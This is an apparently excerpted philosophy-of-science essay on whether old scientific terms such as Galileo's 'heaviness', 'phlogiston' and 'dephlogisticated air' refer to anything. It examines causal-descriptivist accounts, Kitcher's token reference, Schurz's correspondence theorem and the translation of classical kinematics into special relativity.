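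Galileo: d²z/dt² = −g

Newton: d²r/dt² = −GM/r²,

where z is the height above the ground, r the distance from the Earth's centre, M the Earth's mass and G a constant of nature. Galileo's g is constant, but Newton's pull weakens with distance.

Newton's force causes bodies to fall and fits what Galileo said about how they fall. But Rivat concludes that, on Psillos's 1999 account, "heaviness" does not refer to this force, because the force is a relation between two bodies and not an internal quality of one. This conclusion depends on counting "internal" as part of the core description of heaviness. Rivat also reports that Galileo did not commit himself on the deep nature of heaviness. If so, there is a good case for leaving "internal" out, and the conclusion may well change. Psillos's conditions do not specify which reading of Galileo to use.

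Rivat thinks the account has a more general fault, which is that it cannot choose among causes at different scales. The candidate causes of a stone's fall include a property of the stone, a force between the stone and the Earth, a curvature of space-time, and perhaps a collection of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The account can also be too strict. Newton's theory and general relativity give contradictory core descriptions of gravity, but we seem justified in using Newton's near the Earth.

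### Rivat's repair: limiting the domain

Rivat restricts Psillos's conditions to the range where a theory is accurate. The cause must belong to the domain that this range marks out, and the core description must be about that domain. The description no longer has to capture the properties that make the referent the kind of thing it is.

Rivat's example is the discovery of the atomic nucleus. In the early 1910s Rutherford, Geiger and Marsden fired positively charged particles at thin metal foils and found that some bounced back. Rutherford could use the particles' energy to work out a minimum mass and a maximum size for whatever was repelling them, but he could not look inside it. On Rivat's account, "atomic nucleus" therefore referred to a small, dense concentration of charge and not to the individual neutrons within it, and Rutherford's treatment of the nucleus as a point played no part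 in fixing the reference.

Physicists can often estimate the limits of a law before they have a better one. For Galileo's law, Rivat does this by adding correction terms with unknown coefficients:

d²z/dt² = −g(1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …),

where z₀ is the height at which the law breaks down altogether. Careful measurements would give a rough value for z₀ even to someone who had no idea what it stood for. Newton's theory later supplies the answers: z₀ is the radius of the Earth, a₁ is −2 and a₂ is 3. For a stone 100 metres up, the first correction is about 3 parts in 100,000. The corrections stay small near the ground whatever the new physics turns out to be, and this is Rivat's reason for expecting a term's reference to survive a change of theory if its description concerns only the tested range.

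To find the referent of "heaviness", Rivat restricts Newton's theory to heights much smaller than the Earth's radius and leaves the Earth out of the domain. The force per unit mass is then practically the same for every body at every height. He thinks it plausible to reinterpret this quantity as a property of the falling bodies, which is roughly what Galileo described. He admits that this leaves unexplained how a relation can become a property of one thing.

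The solution is a rather generous reading of Galileo. The Earth still pulls on the stone even when it is left out of the domain. The description "internal quality" passes because no experiment near the ground would have shown it to be false, just as nothing in the valley could distinguish the zinc rule from the copper rule. This gives us little reason to think Galileo meant the restricted property.

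### Hao's repair: instructions instead of limits

Hao accepts that Rivat's account works for most successful terms in physics, but objects that it needs a theory that is at least accurate within limits. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen while holding a theory that Hao considers completely wrong, and she thinks he referred to it all the same. Besides, scientists usually learn the exact limits of a theory only from its successor. What they do know at the time is how to carry out their experiments. So Hao builds the description D(x) from two parts:

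- **(a)** the causal properties by which the referent brings about the phenomena;
- **(b)** the experimental set-up and surroundings in which it appears to have those properties.

The second part consists of instructions. For a cloud chamber, a vessel in which charged particles leave visible trails, the instructions might begin with pouring some alcohol into a clear-sided container. They still work after scientists abandon the theory behind them, so the whole description can be exactly true, whereas Putnam had to accept one that was only approximately true. The first part keeps terms from referring too easily. "Phlogiston" fails to refer because burning materials release nothing in the way they were supposed to release phlogiston, however carefully one specifies the conditions.

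The instructions may contain irrelevant details. If the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, a cautious physicist might include that among the conditions, but "electron" would not therefore mean electrons in the northern hemisphere. Hao argues that the description only lets a speaker have the referent in mind, as seeing a cat lets someone name it. Once the name is fixed, its meaning is just the referent. This explains how "beta particle" and "electron" could refer to the same thing before anyone knew it. It also explains how "neutron" could refer to different things when Wolfgang Pauli used it in 1930 for the particle we now call the neutrino and James Chadwick used it in 1932 for the neutron.

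Some terms come before any experiment. When Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, for example, he did not tie them closely to any particular phenomenon. Hao says that until an experiment fixes such a term's reference, the term refers to whatever fits its description, if anything does, which makes her a descriptivist about the early use of some terms.

Hao does not discuss "heaviness", but her account is easy to apply to it. The instructions are to hold a body a few metres above the ground, let it go and time the fall. The causal property is making bodies of every weight speed up at the same steady rate, at least where the air hardly slows them. Anyone who follows the instructions today will find gravity at work, so "heaviness" refers to gravity. Since the instructions are not part of the term's meaning, it refers to gravity everywhere, including the pull that keeps the Moon in orbit.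 Rivat would be more cautious, because he recommends assuming that a term fails to refer in unexplored domains until there is evidence that it refers there.

Hao's account therefore supports mapping Galileo's "heaviness" to gravity, while Rivat's supports mapping it to gravity near the ground, taken as a property of the falling body. Neither author ranks mappings by length, but Hao's is simpler because Rivat's adds conditions to it. The two mappings agree for every fall that Galileo could have timed. To choose between them, we would need to know whether he would have applied the word to the Moon, and we can't learn that from either account.

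Hao's account also has a version of the qua problem. The Earth's rotation reduces the rate at which bodies fall relative to the ground, by about a third of one per cent at the equator. "Heaviness" could refer to the Earth's attraction alone, or to that attraction minus the effect of the rotation. Someone timing falls of a few metres by seventeenth-century methods could not have told the two apart. Hao requires that, in the set-up described, all and only members of the intended kind have the listed properties, but here both candidates have them. This ambiguity is easy to miss in the mapping "heaviness is gravity", because physicists use the word "gravity" for both.

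### Where economy enters

On Lewis's account, simplicity can affect which candidate counts as the nearest fit. An obvious way to measure nearness is by the length of the correction the old theory needs. Galileo's description of heaviness can be made to fit Newton's force by replacing "quality of the body" with "relation between the body and the Earth". But a short correction can remove what mattered most to the speakers. If the miners described korr as a stone that glows after dark, deleting "that glows after dark" is enough to make the description fit the trader's dull stone.

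In the causal theory, simplicity matters when we choose which kind a sample stands for. Wider kinds tend to have shorter definitions because they have fewer conditions. A preference for short definitions therefore favours the widest kind that still excludes everything the speakers rejected. If they had little occasion to reject anything, that kind may be far wider than anything they had in mind.

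Causal descriptivists face it when they decide how long to make D(x). Removing a clause may cost the term its unique referent, but it never reduces the number of things that satisfy the description, so anyone who hopes to find continuity has a motive to keep removing clauses. Rivat gives a principled reason for removing some of them, namely that they go beyond what the theory got right. Hao sets no limit on the length of the experimental conditions, since they aren't part of the term's meaning, but someone still has to decide which causal properties to list.

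## Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air in the Chemical Revolution

The usual view is that "phlogiston" referred to nothing, but it is harder to decide whether "dephlogisticated air" did too. Joseph Priestley introduced the phrase in 1775 and applied it to oxygen, which he had collected in glass vessels and tested on mice. But he meant by it air that has lost its phlogiston, and nothing seems to fit that description if phlogiston does not exist.

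### Phlogiston as a working theory

Phlogiston theory came from the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes how much he could explain with it. He held that bodies expel phlogiston when they burn, and that metals expel it when they turn into calx. According to the theory, air can take up only a limited amount of phlogiston, so a flame dies in a closed jar and no metal turns entirely to calx in a small closed vessel. Followers of the theory thought that animals breathe phlogiston out, so a mouse spoils the air in a jar much as a candle does. The theory also required something to remove phlogiston from the atmosphere, and Stahl thought plants did this.

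Smelting was calcination in reverse. Charcoal heated with a calx gave its phlogiston to the calx, producing metal. Stahl's evidence included an experiment with tin. Molten tin acquires a coat of ash, which turns back into tin if one stirs in a little oil, pitch or tallow. Since several fuels had the same effect, it was reasonable to suppose that they shared an ingredient.

Chemists could also make predictions with the theory. In 1783 Priestley predicted that a calx would turn into metal if he heated it in "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he then took to be phlogiston itself. He focused sunlight on red lead, a calx of lead, and obtained the metal. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, quotes Priestley's conclusion that the calx "was actually imbibing something from the air".

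The main difficulty was that a metal gains weight when it becomes calx. One of Stahl's explanations was that a calx is denser than its metal, although Robert Boyle had already known that it is less dense. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and buoys up whatever contains it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose Chardenon. Later chemists gave a better explanation, that the metal takes something in as the phlogiston leaves. Henry Cavendish thought this was water, and Richard Kirwan thought it was water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). This accounted for the extra weight, but it required a second substance in every calcination.

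Blumenthal and Ladyman mention another problem with the phlogiston theory. It holds that a calx needs phlogiston from another body to become metal again, yet chemists knew that heat alone turns the calx of mercury back into mercury.

### Priestley's gas and Lavoisier's explanation

Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints, with notes, Priestley's account of heating mercury calx on 1 August 1774 with a burning lens twelve inches across. He collected the gas and found that a candle burned in it with a remarkably vigorous flame. At first he took it for a modified form of "nitrous air" (nitric oxide), because he had seen a similar flame only in that. By early March 1775 he was telling a friend that it was common air. Then, on 8 March, he put a full-grown mouse into two ounce-measures of the gas. The mouse would have lived about a quarter of an hour in that much common air, but it lasted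 half an hour and revived when he held it to the fire.

He then measured how good the gas was by mixing it with nitrous air, which reduces the volume of any air fit for breathing. He concluded that it was between four and five times as good as common air. In modern terms, nitrous air is nitric oxide, which combines with oxygen, and the product dissolves in the water below. Air is about 21 per cent oxygen, so pure oxygen should be about 4.8 times as good.

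In *An Account of Further Discoveries in Air*, Priestley explained why he called this air "dephlogisticated". He believed he had proved that air is fit to breathe to the extent that it can take up phlogiston from the lungs. He reasoned that an air that can take up an unusual amount must contain unusually little already.

Priestley had told Antoine Lavoisier about the gas in Paris in October 1774. Lavoisier began similar experiments the next month and reported them in the spring without mentioning Priestley. He eventually concluded that a calx is metal plus oxygen, and that the weight of the oxygen accounts for the weight the metal gains. He explained burning in the same way, adding that the heat comes from caloric, a fluid that oxygen gas releases as it combines. He could also explain the lead experiment of 1783, in which the calx had seemed to absorb the inflammable air. Oxygen from the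 calx had joined the inflammable air to make water, which Priestley had missed because he was working over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water. Chang points out, however, that Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory implied the same result.

### The candidates for "phlogiston"

A modern chemist who wants to get correct predictions out of an old textbook has several things to try in place of "phlogiston":

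| "Phlogiston" is... | Where the rule works | What it gets wrong or needs added |
|---|---|---|
| oxygen | nowhere, as it stands | oxygen enters where phlogiston should leave |
| the absence of oxygen | burning in air, calcination, smelting, breathing | burning in chlorine |
| hydrogen | turning a calx into metal with inflammable air | every calx must also contain water |
| electrons | calcination, burning metals in chlorine, splitting water by electricity | the calx must also take up oxygen |
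| nothing | nowhere | it yields no predictions |

The second rule works by simple algebra. Write φ for phlogiston and O for oxygen. The old account of calcination was

metal → calx + φ.

Replacing φ with −O gives metal → calx − O, and moving the oxygen to the other side gives

metal + O → calx,

which is Lavoisier's account. The weights come out right too. A hundred grams of mercury yield about 108 grams of calx, so the phlogiston that left must have weighed −8 grams, and the oxygen that entered weighs 8 grams. In smelting, charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx, which under the same rule means that charcoal takes oxygen from it.

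Priestley ranked gases from least to most phlogiston: dephlogisticated air, common air, phlogisticated air (mostly nitrogen) and nitrous air. Even this ranking is correct if "phlogiston" is read as "absence of oxygen", because it then orders the gases from most to least by how much oxygen they can supply. Dephlogisticated air is all oxygen, common air is about a fifth oxygen, phlogisticated air supplies none, and nitrous air takes oxygen away from other gases. But Priestley also thought that all four had a common basis in nitrous acid, which is false however "phlogiston" is read.

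Hydrogen does surprisingly well if we use Cavendish's theory of 1784. He wrote that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to the same thing as removing its phlogiston and adding water. In symbols,

O = H₂O − φ, so φ = H₂O − O = H₂.

The 100 grams of mercury now lose 1 gram of hydrogen and gain 9 grams of water, which again makes 108 grams. The mercury never contained any hydrogen, but the arithmetic is correct. Because two quite different substitutions give the right weights, getting the weights right is poor evidence of what anyone meant.

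The case for identifying phlogiston with electrons goes back to 1800, when experimenters first split water with a battery. Hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at the other, almost two inches away, which was puzzling if both came from the same particles of water. Johann Wilhelm Ritter proposed that water is an element that forms hydrogen by combining with negative electricity and oxygen by combining with positive. Chang notes that if we read "phlogiston" for negative electricity, Ritter's proposal is very close to Cavendish's view that hydrogen is phlogisticated water and oxygen is dephlogisticated water. Water does gain electrons at the wire where hydrogen forms and lose them at the other. Metals also lose electrons when they burn, whether in oxygen or in chlorine. Stahl's followers credited phlogiston with making metals malleable, which modern physicists attribute largely to mobile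 electrons. But when a metal becomes calx, its electrons pass to the oxygen, which stays in the calx, rather than escaping into the air. They also weigh far too little to affect the scales.

None of these authors ranks the candidates by length. By the definition of economy used so far, the absence of oxygen is the most economical candidate for burning in air, calcination, smelting and breathing, because it needs no additions in those cases. "Phlogiston is nothing" is a shorter rule, but we would then have to list every correct prediction separately.

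### Whether anyone meant the absence of oxygen

Chemists' statements about phlogiston are evidence against this reading. Stahl argued that phlogiston was a real material because one could add it to bodies and remove it from them. Priestley thought for a time that he had collected it in a jar.

Phlogiston theorists' response to the weight problem is better evidence that they did not use "phlogiston" to mean the lack of something. If they had, they could have welcomed the finding that a calx weighs more than the original metal. Chang says that only a few accepted a negative weight for phlogiston. They usually kept the claim that phlogiston leaves the metal and added that another substance enters it.

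Cavendish came closest to the modern substitution. In 1785 he wrote that removing dephlogisticated air from a substance was equivalent to adding phlogiston to it. But in 1784 he had treated his own theory and Lavoisier's as two opinions, and said it would be very hard to find out by experiment which was truer. If he had meant by "phlogiston" only the absence of dephlogisticated air, there would have been much less difference between the two theories to test.

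Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists accepted oxygen to account for weights but kept phlogiston to account for what we would call energy. Since these chemists used the two words to explain different things, they can hardly have meant "the absence of oxygen" by "phlogiston". The simplest mapping, which equates the two, therefore does not preserve the meaning of "phlogiston".

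### Kitcher's account of "dephlogisticated air"

For "dephlogisticated air" the shortest mapping is "oxygen", and it fits the gas in Priestley's vessels. It fits his explanation of the name much less well. Kitcher deals with this by asking what each token refers to, a token being a single use of a term on one occasion. His procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start, as before, from the best explanation of the speaker's words, assuming that her beliefs and desires are connected with one another and with the world much as ours are (Richard Grandy's "principle of humanity").
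2. Trace that explanation back to an initiating event. In some of these events a person is in causal contact with a thing, and in others a person intends to refer to whatever fits a description. If the speaker borrowed the word, the event may lie far in the past and involve somebody else.
3. Take whatever that event singles out as the referent of the token. If it singles out nothing, the token is empty.

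The reference potential of a term is the set of events that speakers would accept as initiating events for it. Kitcher thinks that scientific terms usually have a mixed set, because people doing different kinds of research find it convenient to pick out a substance in different ways. By using one word, they presuppose that all these ways pick out the same thing, which may be false.

The event that fixes a token's reference depends on the speaker's intentions. Kitcher says scientists try to follow three maxims: *Conformity* (refer to what others refer to), *Naturalism* (refer to natural kinds) and *Clarity* (refer to what you can specify). When the maxims conflict, a scientist prioritizes one, usually without noticing, and may prioritize another the next day.

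Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, quote Kitcher's later application of this to Priestley. Sometimes Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" intending to refer to whatever remains when the substance emitted in burning is removed from air. Burning bodies emit no such substance, so those tokens referred to nothing. At other times he intended to refer to the gas that he and the mice had breathed, and those tokens referred to oxygen.

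Some of Priestley's sentences are easy to sort in this way. He reported that a sample of red lead gave "a considerable quantity of dephlogisticated air, and very little fixed air". The best explanation of this remark is that he had collected and tested the gas, so this token of "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen. Elsewhere he says his next task was to find out how the gas came to be "so much dephlogisticated". Here he is relying on the description, since he is asking how the gas lost phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

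The sentence in which Priestley introduces the name "dephlogisticated air" is much harder to interpret. He labels a gas he had in front of him and gives the phlogiston theory as the reason for the label. Naturalism favours oxygen as the referent, while Clarity favours whatever fits the theory's description, and nothing does. Priestley had no reason to choose between the two because he thought the gas in front of him fit the description.

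### Whether the tokens can be told apart

The philosopher Christina McLeish argues that Kitcher cannot separate the tokens that refer from those that do not, and calls this the discrimination problem. She considers three ways he might try to separate them. He could rely on what modern chemists know about the gas, but then Priestley's success would depend on what is in our minds instead of his. He could rely on facts independent of anyone's mind, such as what was in the vessel, but its contents belong to many kinds at once, which is the qua problem again. Finally, he could ask what Priestley would have said if he had learned that there was no phlogiston. McLeish doubts that there is always a fact about this, and sees no reason why it should determine what Priestley referred to in his actual situation.

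Stathis Psillos makes a related objection, quoted in Brigandt's *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress* (2005). Psillos argues that a scientist who believes a description fits the stuff in front of him intends to refer both to that stuff and to whatever fits the description, so neither intention is dominant. He adds that Priestley would have made the same assertions about the gas whether he picked it out by theory or by its observable properties. Brigandt complains that Kitcher gives no criterion for telling which of a speaker's statements fix reference and which merely express beliefs about the referent.

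These objections seem right about the naming sentence. For the red lead sentence, though, we have more evidence than what Priestley would have said. Between August 1774 and March 1775 he repeatedly changed his mind about what the gas was, but kept talking about the same gas, "the air from *mercurius calcinatus*". This is good evidence that he was following the sample and not a description, though it doesn't give us a rule for sorting every use of the term. Partial reference, in which a term refers to several things to some degree, doesn't help much with the rest, because oxygen is the only real candidate.

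Even if a token of "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, it does not follow that dephlogisticated air exists. Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, imagines someone who believes that light consists of conscious Gremlins and asks us to draw the shade because the Gremlins are hurting his eyes. We understand that the speaker is talking about light, and we draw the shade without believing in Gremlins.

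Kitcher wants to credit Priestley with discovering truths, for example that oxygen supports burning better than common air does. Bishop and Stich reply that showing Priestley referred to oxygen is not enough. Kitcher also needs the principle that a statement is true if the thing its subject refers to has the property the statement attributes to it. Any acceptable theory of reference must satisfy that principle, but rival theories assign different referents, and Kitcher has not shown that his theory is the one that satisfies it.

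### What reference leaves out

In *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, Ladyman (2009) argues that phlogiston theorists correctly described part of the causal or lawlike structure of the world. He allows that some of their central terms can count as referring, but denies that a defence of scientific realism should depend on whether they do. He thinks the case fits ontic structural realism, which takes the structure of the world to be more fundamental than the objects in it.

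The algebra above illustrates this well. Smelting undoes calcination, and burning and breathing have the same effect on air, whatever we put in place of φ. (Gerhard Schurz has proved a general theorem about when successful old terms have counterparts of this kind.) Ladyman's approach explains well how a theory about a nonexistent substance could be so useful. It helps less in finding out what chemists meant, because candidates as different as hydrogen and the absence of oxygen can preserve the same relations.

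Brigandt mainly objects that an account based on reference omits what scientists use concepts for. On his view, having a concept partly means being able to make certain inferences and give certain explanations with it. Two chemists may refer to the same gas without knowing it, and this shared reference does not show how either could persuade the other.

Priestley asked how the gas became "so much dephlogisticated", a sensible question for him that led him to test one preparation of lead after another. If we translate "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen", the question becomes how oxygen came to lose its phlogiston, which Lavoisier would have had no reason to ask. The translation picks out the same gas but leaves out Priestley's reason for the next experiment. Whether that counts as a loss of meaning depends on how much we include in meaning, but a historian who used only this translation would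 find Priestley's work very hard to follow.

### Chang's case for phlogiston

Chang thinks that historians have exaggerated how decisively Lavoisier won. Lavoisier held that the heat of burning comes from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, and some things burn in chlorine with no oxygen at all. He also held that every acid contains oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. Chang also disputes the argument that Lavoisier's theory was simpler because it explained burning with three factors (the fuel, the base of oxygen gas and caloric) where his opponents needed four. He replies that Lavoisier also counted light as a substance, and that some phlogiston theorists did without caloric, so the count could easily go the other way. Counting substances also does not measure the length of a mapping for "phlogiston".

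Many chemists did not convert, and until at least 1810 some hoped or feared that Humphry Davy would bring phlogiston back. Chang's evidence somewhat supports the view that chemists abandoned it too early. Blumenthal and Ladyman are much less sympathetic, finding that each of the main later versions either reached an impasse or contained something other phlogiston theorists could not accept, and that Cavendish's and Priestley's versions were inconsistent in many places. This is a strong reason to have given up those versions, though it doesn't show that nobody could have produced a better one.

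Chemists who followed Ritter could have gone on using "phlogiston" for negative electricity, and their successors could have used it for electrons. Textbooks would then probably say that Stahl discovered phlogiston but wrongly thought it passed from the metal into the air, even though everything Stahl said and did would have been the same.

Like "dephlogisticated air", the word "oxygen" described the gas incorrectly. Lavoisier coined it to mean "acid-generator", but oxygen is not what makes acids acidic. Chemists rejected that idea and kept the word, and hardly anyone now says that Lavoisier was referring to nothing. That later chemists kept his word and dropped Priestley's is therefore weak evidence that only Lavoisier had been talking about the gas.

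## Formal proofs that successful old terms have counterparts

A modern chemist can replace "phlogiston" with something else and still get correct predictions. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed past theories that had predicted well although they described a world quite unlike the one in present theories, and he denied that such theories correspond systematically to their successors. In reply, Schurz proves in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* that, under certain conditions, any later theory that keeps an earlier theory's success must contain a counterpart of any expression responsible for that success.

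### What the theorem requires

Call the old theory T and its successor T\*. Leaving out a variable for time, Schurz's conditions are as follows:

1. Followers of T and T\* can describe experiments and their results in a shared vocabulary that belongs to neither theory. The domain A in which T succeeded divides into at least two kinds of circumstance, A₁, …, Aₙ.
2. T contains a theoretical expression φ with a measurement condition for each kind of circumstance. In Aᵢ, a thing x satisfies φ exactly when it shows a certain reaction Rᵢ:

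   Aᵢ(x) → (φ(x) ↔ Rᵢ(x)).

Anyone who has seen how x reacts in one kind of circumstance can therefore predict how it will react in another.
3. T\* implies the same predictions through some theoretical description of x.
4. In both theories, a theoretical description of a thing does not by itself imply which circumstances the thing will get into. For example, the chemical nature of a metal does not determine whether anyone drops it into acid.

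If these conditions hold, T\* contains an expression φ\* such that T and T\* together imply

A(x) → (φ(x) ↔ φ\*(x)).

This is a correspondence relation, meaning that within the domain the old expression applies exactly when the new one does. Schurz shows that T\* and the measurement conditions for φ are consistent with each other and are enough to derive this relation. The derivation therefore doesn't depend on combining T with T\*, since the two would imply anything if they contradicted each other.

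### A metal in air and a metal in acid

Suppose that A₁ is heating a metal in air and R₁ is forming a calx, while A₂ is putting the metal into hydrochloric acid and R₂ is dissolving to form a salt. According to the phlogiston theory, a metal does both because it is rich in phlogiston. A chemist who had seen it form a calx could predict that it would dissolve, without ever having tried it in acid. Modern chemists must be able to make the same prediction, and experience of metals in air is not enough for that. They need a description of the metal that connects the two reactions. With only two kinds of circumstance, the proof is short:

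1. Modern chemistry contains a description P that is true of anything that forms a calx in air, and anything that is P dissolves in acid. It also contains a description N that is true of anything that fails to form a calx in air, and anything that is N fails to dissolve.
2. Nothing can be both P and N. Such a thing would have to dissolve in acid and also fail to, so the theory would imply that it never gets into acid. Condition 4 rules this out.
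3. In air, therefore, a thing is P exactly when it forms a calx. If it forms one, it is P by step 1. If it does not, it is N, and so by step 2 it is not P.
4. The predictions from acid to air provide a description P′ in the same way. In acid, a thing is P′ exactly when it dissolves, and anything that is P′ forms a calx in air.
5. Let φ\* be "P or P′". In air, things satisfy φ\* exactly when they form a calx, and in acid exactly when they dissolve.
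6. By condition 2, the same is true of "rich in phlogiston". So in both kinds of circumstance, the old expression applies exactly when φ\* does.

Schurz's general proof likewise starts with separate descriptions for positive and negative results, and uses condition 4 to merge them into one.

Modern chemistry does not support the prediction for every metal. Mercury, for example, forms a calx when heated in air but does not dissolve in hydrochloric acid. The conditions hold exactly only if the domain excludes mercury and some other metals.

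The proof also fails if φ has only one measurement condition. Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, which had a separate cause for each kind of motion. Nobody could observe one kind of motion, infer its cause and use that cause to predict another kind. Newton's theory therefore had no such predictions to preserve, and the theorem gives no counterparts for Aristotle's causes. The proof fails for the same reason when a theory explains each event by some power that wanted it to happen. It also fails for the miners' theory of korr, since the glow was their only sign of korr.

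### Which phlogiston expressions have counterparts

Schurz derives two correspondences for the phlogiston theory:

- Being rich in phlogiston corresponds to being electropositive, which means tending to give up electrons.
- Dephlogistication, the release of phlogiston, corresponds to giving up electrons to the atoms of another substance.

Schurz and Votsis (2014), in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, set out the reactions in both theories. In simplified form, they are:

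| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| metal heated in air | the metal gives phlogiston to the air | the metal gives electrons to oxygen |
| metal put into acid | the metal releases phlogiston as inflammable air | the metal gives electrons to hydrogen ions, which escape as hydrogen |
| calx heated with coal | the coal gives phlogiston to the calx | carbon takes the oxygen, and the metal gets electrons back |
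| calx heated in inflammable air | the calx absorbs phlogiston | hydrogen takes the oxygen, and the metal gets electrons back |

The change in the metal matches in every row, but no single substance corresponds to phlogiston throughout. A metal reacting with acid produces inflammable air (hydrogen), but a metal heated in air does not. Schurz concludes that "phlogiston" itself was empirically underdetermined. Chemists could test whether a substance was rich in phlogiston and whether it had lost some, but these tests did not determine what phlogiston was.

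Neither paper ranks mappings by length. Reading "phlogiston" as the absence of oxygen gives the shortest rule for burning and smelting, but hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, so the rule needs an exception to cover metals dissolving in acid. Reading "dephlogistication" as giving up electrons is then shorter. The shortest mapping therefore depends on which of the old theory's successes we count, and that choice can't change what a chemist meant in 1775.

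### Economy outside the domain

T\* may contain several counterparts of φ. According to a corollary of the theorem, T\* then implies that they agree throughout the domain:

A(x) → (φ₁\*(x) ↔ φ₂\*(x)).

Within the domain where the old theory succeeded, all the translation rules apply the old word to the same things, so a translator may as well use the shortest. Outside that domain the rules can disagree, and preferring the shortest then affects what the old word applies to. The old speakers' practice offers the least guidance there, because the old theory failed or nobody had tried it. Schurz's example is Newton's "mass", for which relativity has two candidate counterparts that are nearly equal at low speeds. He notes that joining the candidates with "or" would give a single counterpart, but calls this a formal trick that leaves the ambiguity in place.

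The corollary requires that the new theory *imply* that the two rules agree, not just that they agree on every known sample. Suppose the miners had known a second reaction of korr, so that the theorem applied. The zinc rule and the copper rule sort all 800 stones alike, but they would still not both be counterparts, because chemists know that zinc sulphide can lack copper and that it then does not glow.

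### Translating classical kinematics into relativity

Logicians have also compared whole theories of motion. Lefever and Székely (2017), in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, take special relativity and the classical kinematics of the late nineteenth century, when physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. They state both theories as axioms about unaccelerated observers. In both, observers assign coordinates to the same events, see one another move in straight lines, and agree on the distance between two events that are simultaneous for both of them. The main differences are:

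| | Classical kinematics | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Time between two events | the same for every observer | no such axiom |
| Speed of light | the same in every direction for at least one observer, who is at rest in the ether | the same in every direction for every observer |
| Speeds open to observers | any finite speed | any speed below that of light |

A translation replaces each basic relation of one theory with a formula of the other, and leaves unchanged arithmetic and words such as "not" and "every". Two theories are *definitionally equivalent* if each can be translated into the other so that theorems become theorems, and translating any sentence there and back yields a sentence equivalent to the original.

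Lefever and Székely prove that classical kinematics and special relativity are not equivalent in this sense, but become so if one adds an ether to relativity. This takes one undefined predicate, "is an ether observer", and one axiom, that there is an observer such that the ether observers are exactly those at rest relative to it. Without this addition, classical kinematics cannot be translated into relativity. Relativity has models in which a symmetry takes any observer to any other, but no symmetry of the classical theory takes an observer to one moving through the ether at a different speed.

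In the other direction, relativity translates into classical kinematics without any addition, by a method of setting clocks with light. An observer sends out a signal at time t₀. It bounces off something and returns at t₂. She assumes that the light took equally long each way, so she dates the reflection (t₀ + t₂)/2 and places it at a distance of c(t₂ − t₀)/2. In classical physics her assumption is false if she is moving through the ether at speed v. But if she makes it anyway and slows her clock by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), she gets

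t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²) and x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²),

where t and x are the coordinates that an observer at rest in the ether would use. This is the Lorentz transformation of special relativity. So a believer in the ether could accept every theorem of relativity as a truth about coordinates that observers obtain by this procedure.

Madarász, Stannett and Székely (2025), in *On Andréka's Conjecture that special relativity is the only possible conceptual reduct*, prove that the other classical concepts missing from relativity are like the ether in this respect. They describe relativistic spacetime by a single relation, which holds between two events if light could travel from one to the other. Classical spacetime has simultaneity as a second relation. If we add to the relativistic version any concept that is definable only in the classical one, we get back the whole of classical spacetime,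 so we can't restore just one of the lost concepts.

### Whether "time" and "length" keep their meanings

Lefever and Székely's translation needs only one extra predicate, but they say that it does not preserve simultaneity, speed, distance or time difference. They illustrate this with the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which compared light beams travelling at right angles and found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether. Suppose an observer moves through the ether at 60 per cent of the speed of light. In the relativistic description, one mirror is a light-second ahead of her and another is a light-second to her side. Her two light signals reach the mirrors simultaneously and return after 2 seconds. Lefever and Székely's formulas give a classical description of the same events in which the mirror ahead is only 0.8 light-seconds away, the signals reach the mirrors 0.75 seconds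 apart, and the round trip takes 2.5 seconds.

When we translate classical kinematics into relativity with an ether, the classical "time between two events" becomes the time between them on clocks at rest in the ether. Physicists in 1880 assumed that a good clock keeps time however it moves. Under the translation, a clock moving through the ether runs slow, but at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second it loses only about 0.4 milliseconds a day, too little for anyone then to have noticed. Classical practice therefore fits both readings of "time" about equally well, as time in the ether or as time on whatever clock one is using. The translation uses the first reading, but not because of evidence about what physicists meant.

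The translation also depends on the ether, which relativity does without. Using it today would require choosing a frame of reference to replace the ether's. The classical test for being at rest in the ether is whether light has the same speed in every direction, and according to relativity every unaccelerated observer passes it.

Definitional equivalence is a very permissive standard. Observers can move faster than light in classical kinematics but not in relativistic kinematics, so Lefever and Székely first translate classical kinematics into a version in which they cannot. This step replaces an observer's speed V relative to the ether, measured in multiples of the speed of light, with V/(1 + V). An observer moving at nine times the speed of light becomes one moving at nine tenths of it. Lefever and Székely acknowledge that this step, unlike the method of setting clocks, has no physical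 basis. The translation is mathematically correct, but nobody would infer from it that "nine times the speed of light" had meant "nine tenths of the speed of light".

### Correspondence, reference and structure

The obvious objection to using such results in a theory of reference is that a term can correspond to something without referring to it. If the wiring in a house works, the hall lamp is lit exactly when the switch is down, but "lit" does not refer to the position of the switch.

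Schurz accepts part of this. He says that his correspondences do not preserve all of an expression's meaning, and that they are true because of how the world is rather than because of what the words mean. He claims that we can reassign "dephlogistication" to the giving up of electrons and all its measurement conditions will remain true, not that phlogiston leaves a metal whenever electrons do. He describes this as the old term referring *indirectly* to the electron process. This establishes that a mapping is available, but the fact that later interpreters can reassign a word is not evidence of what its original users meant by it.

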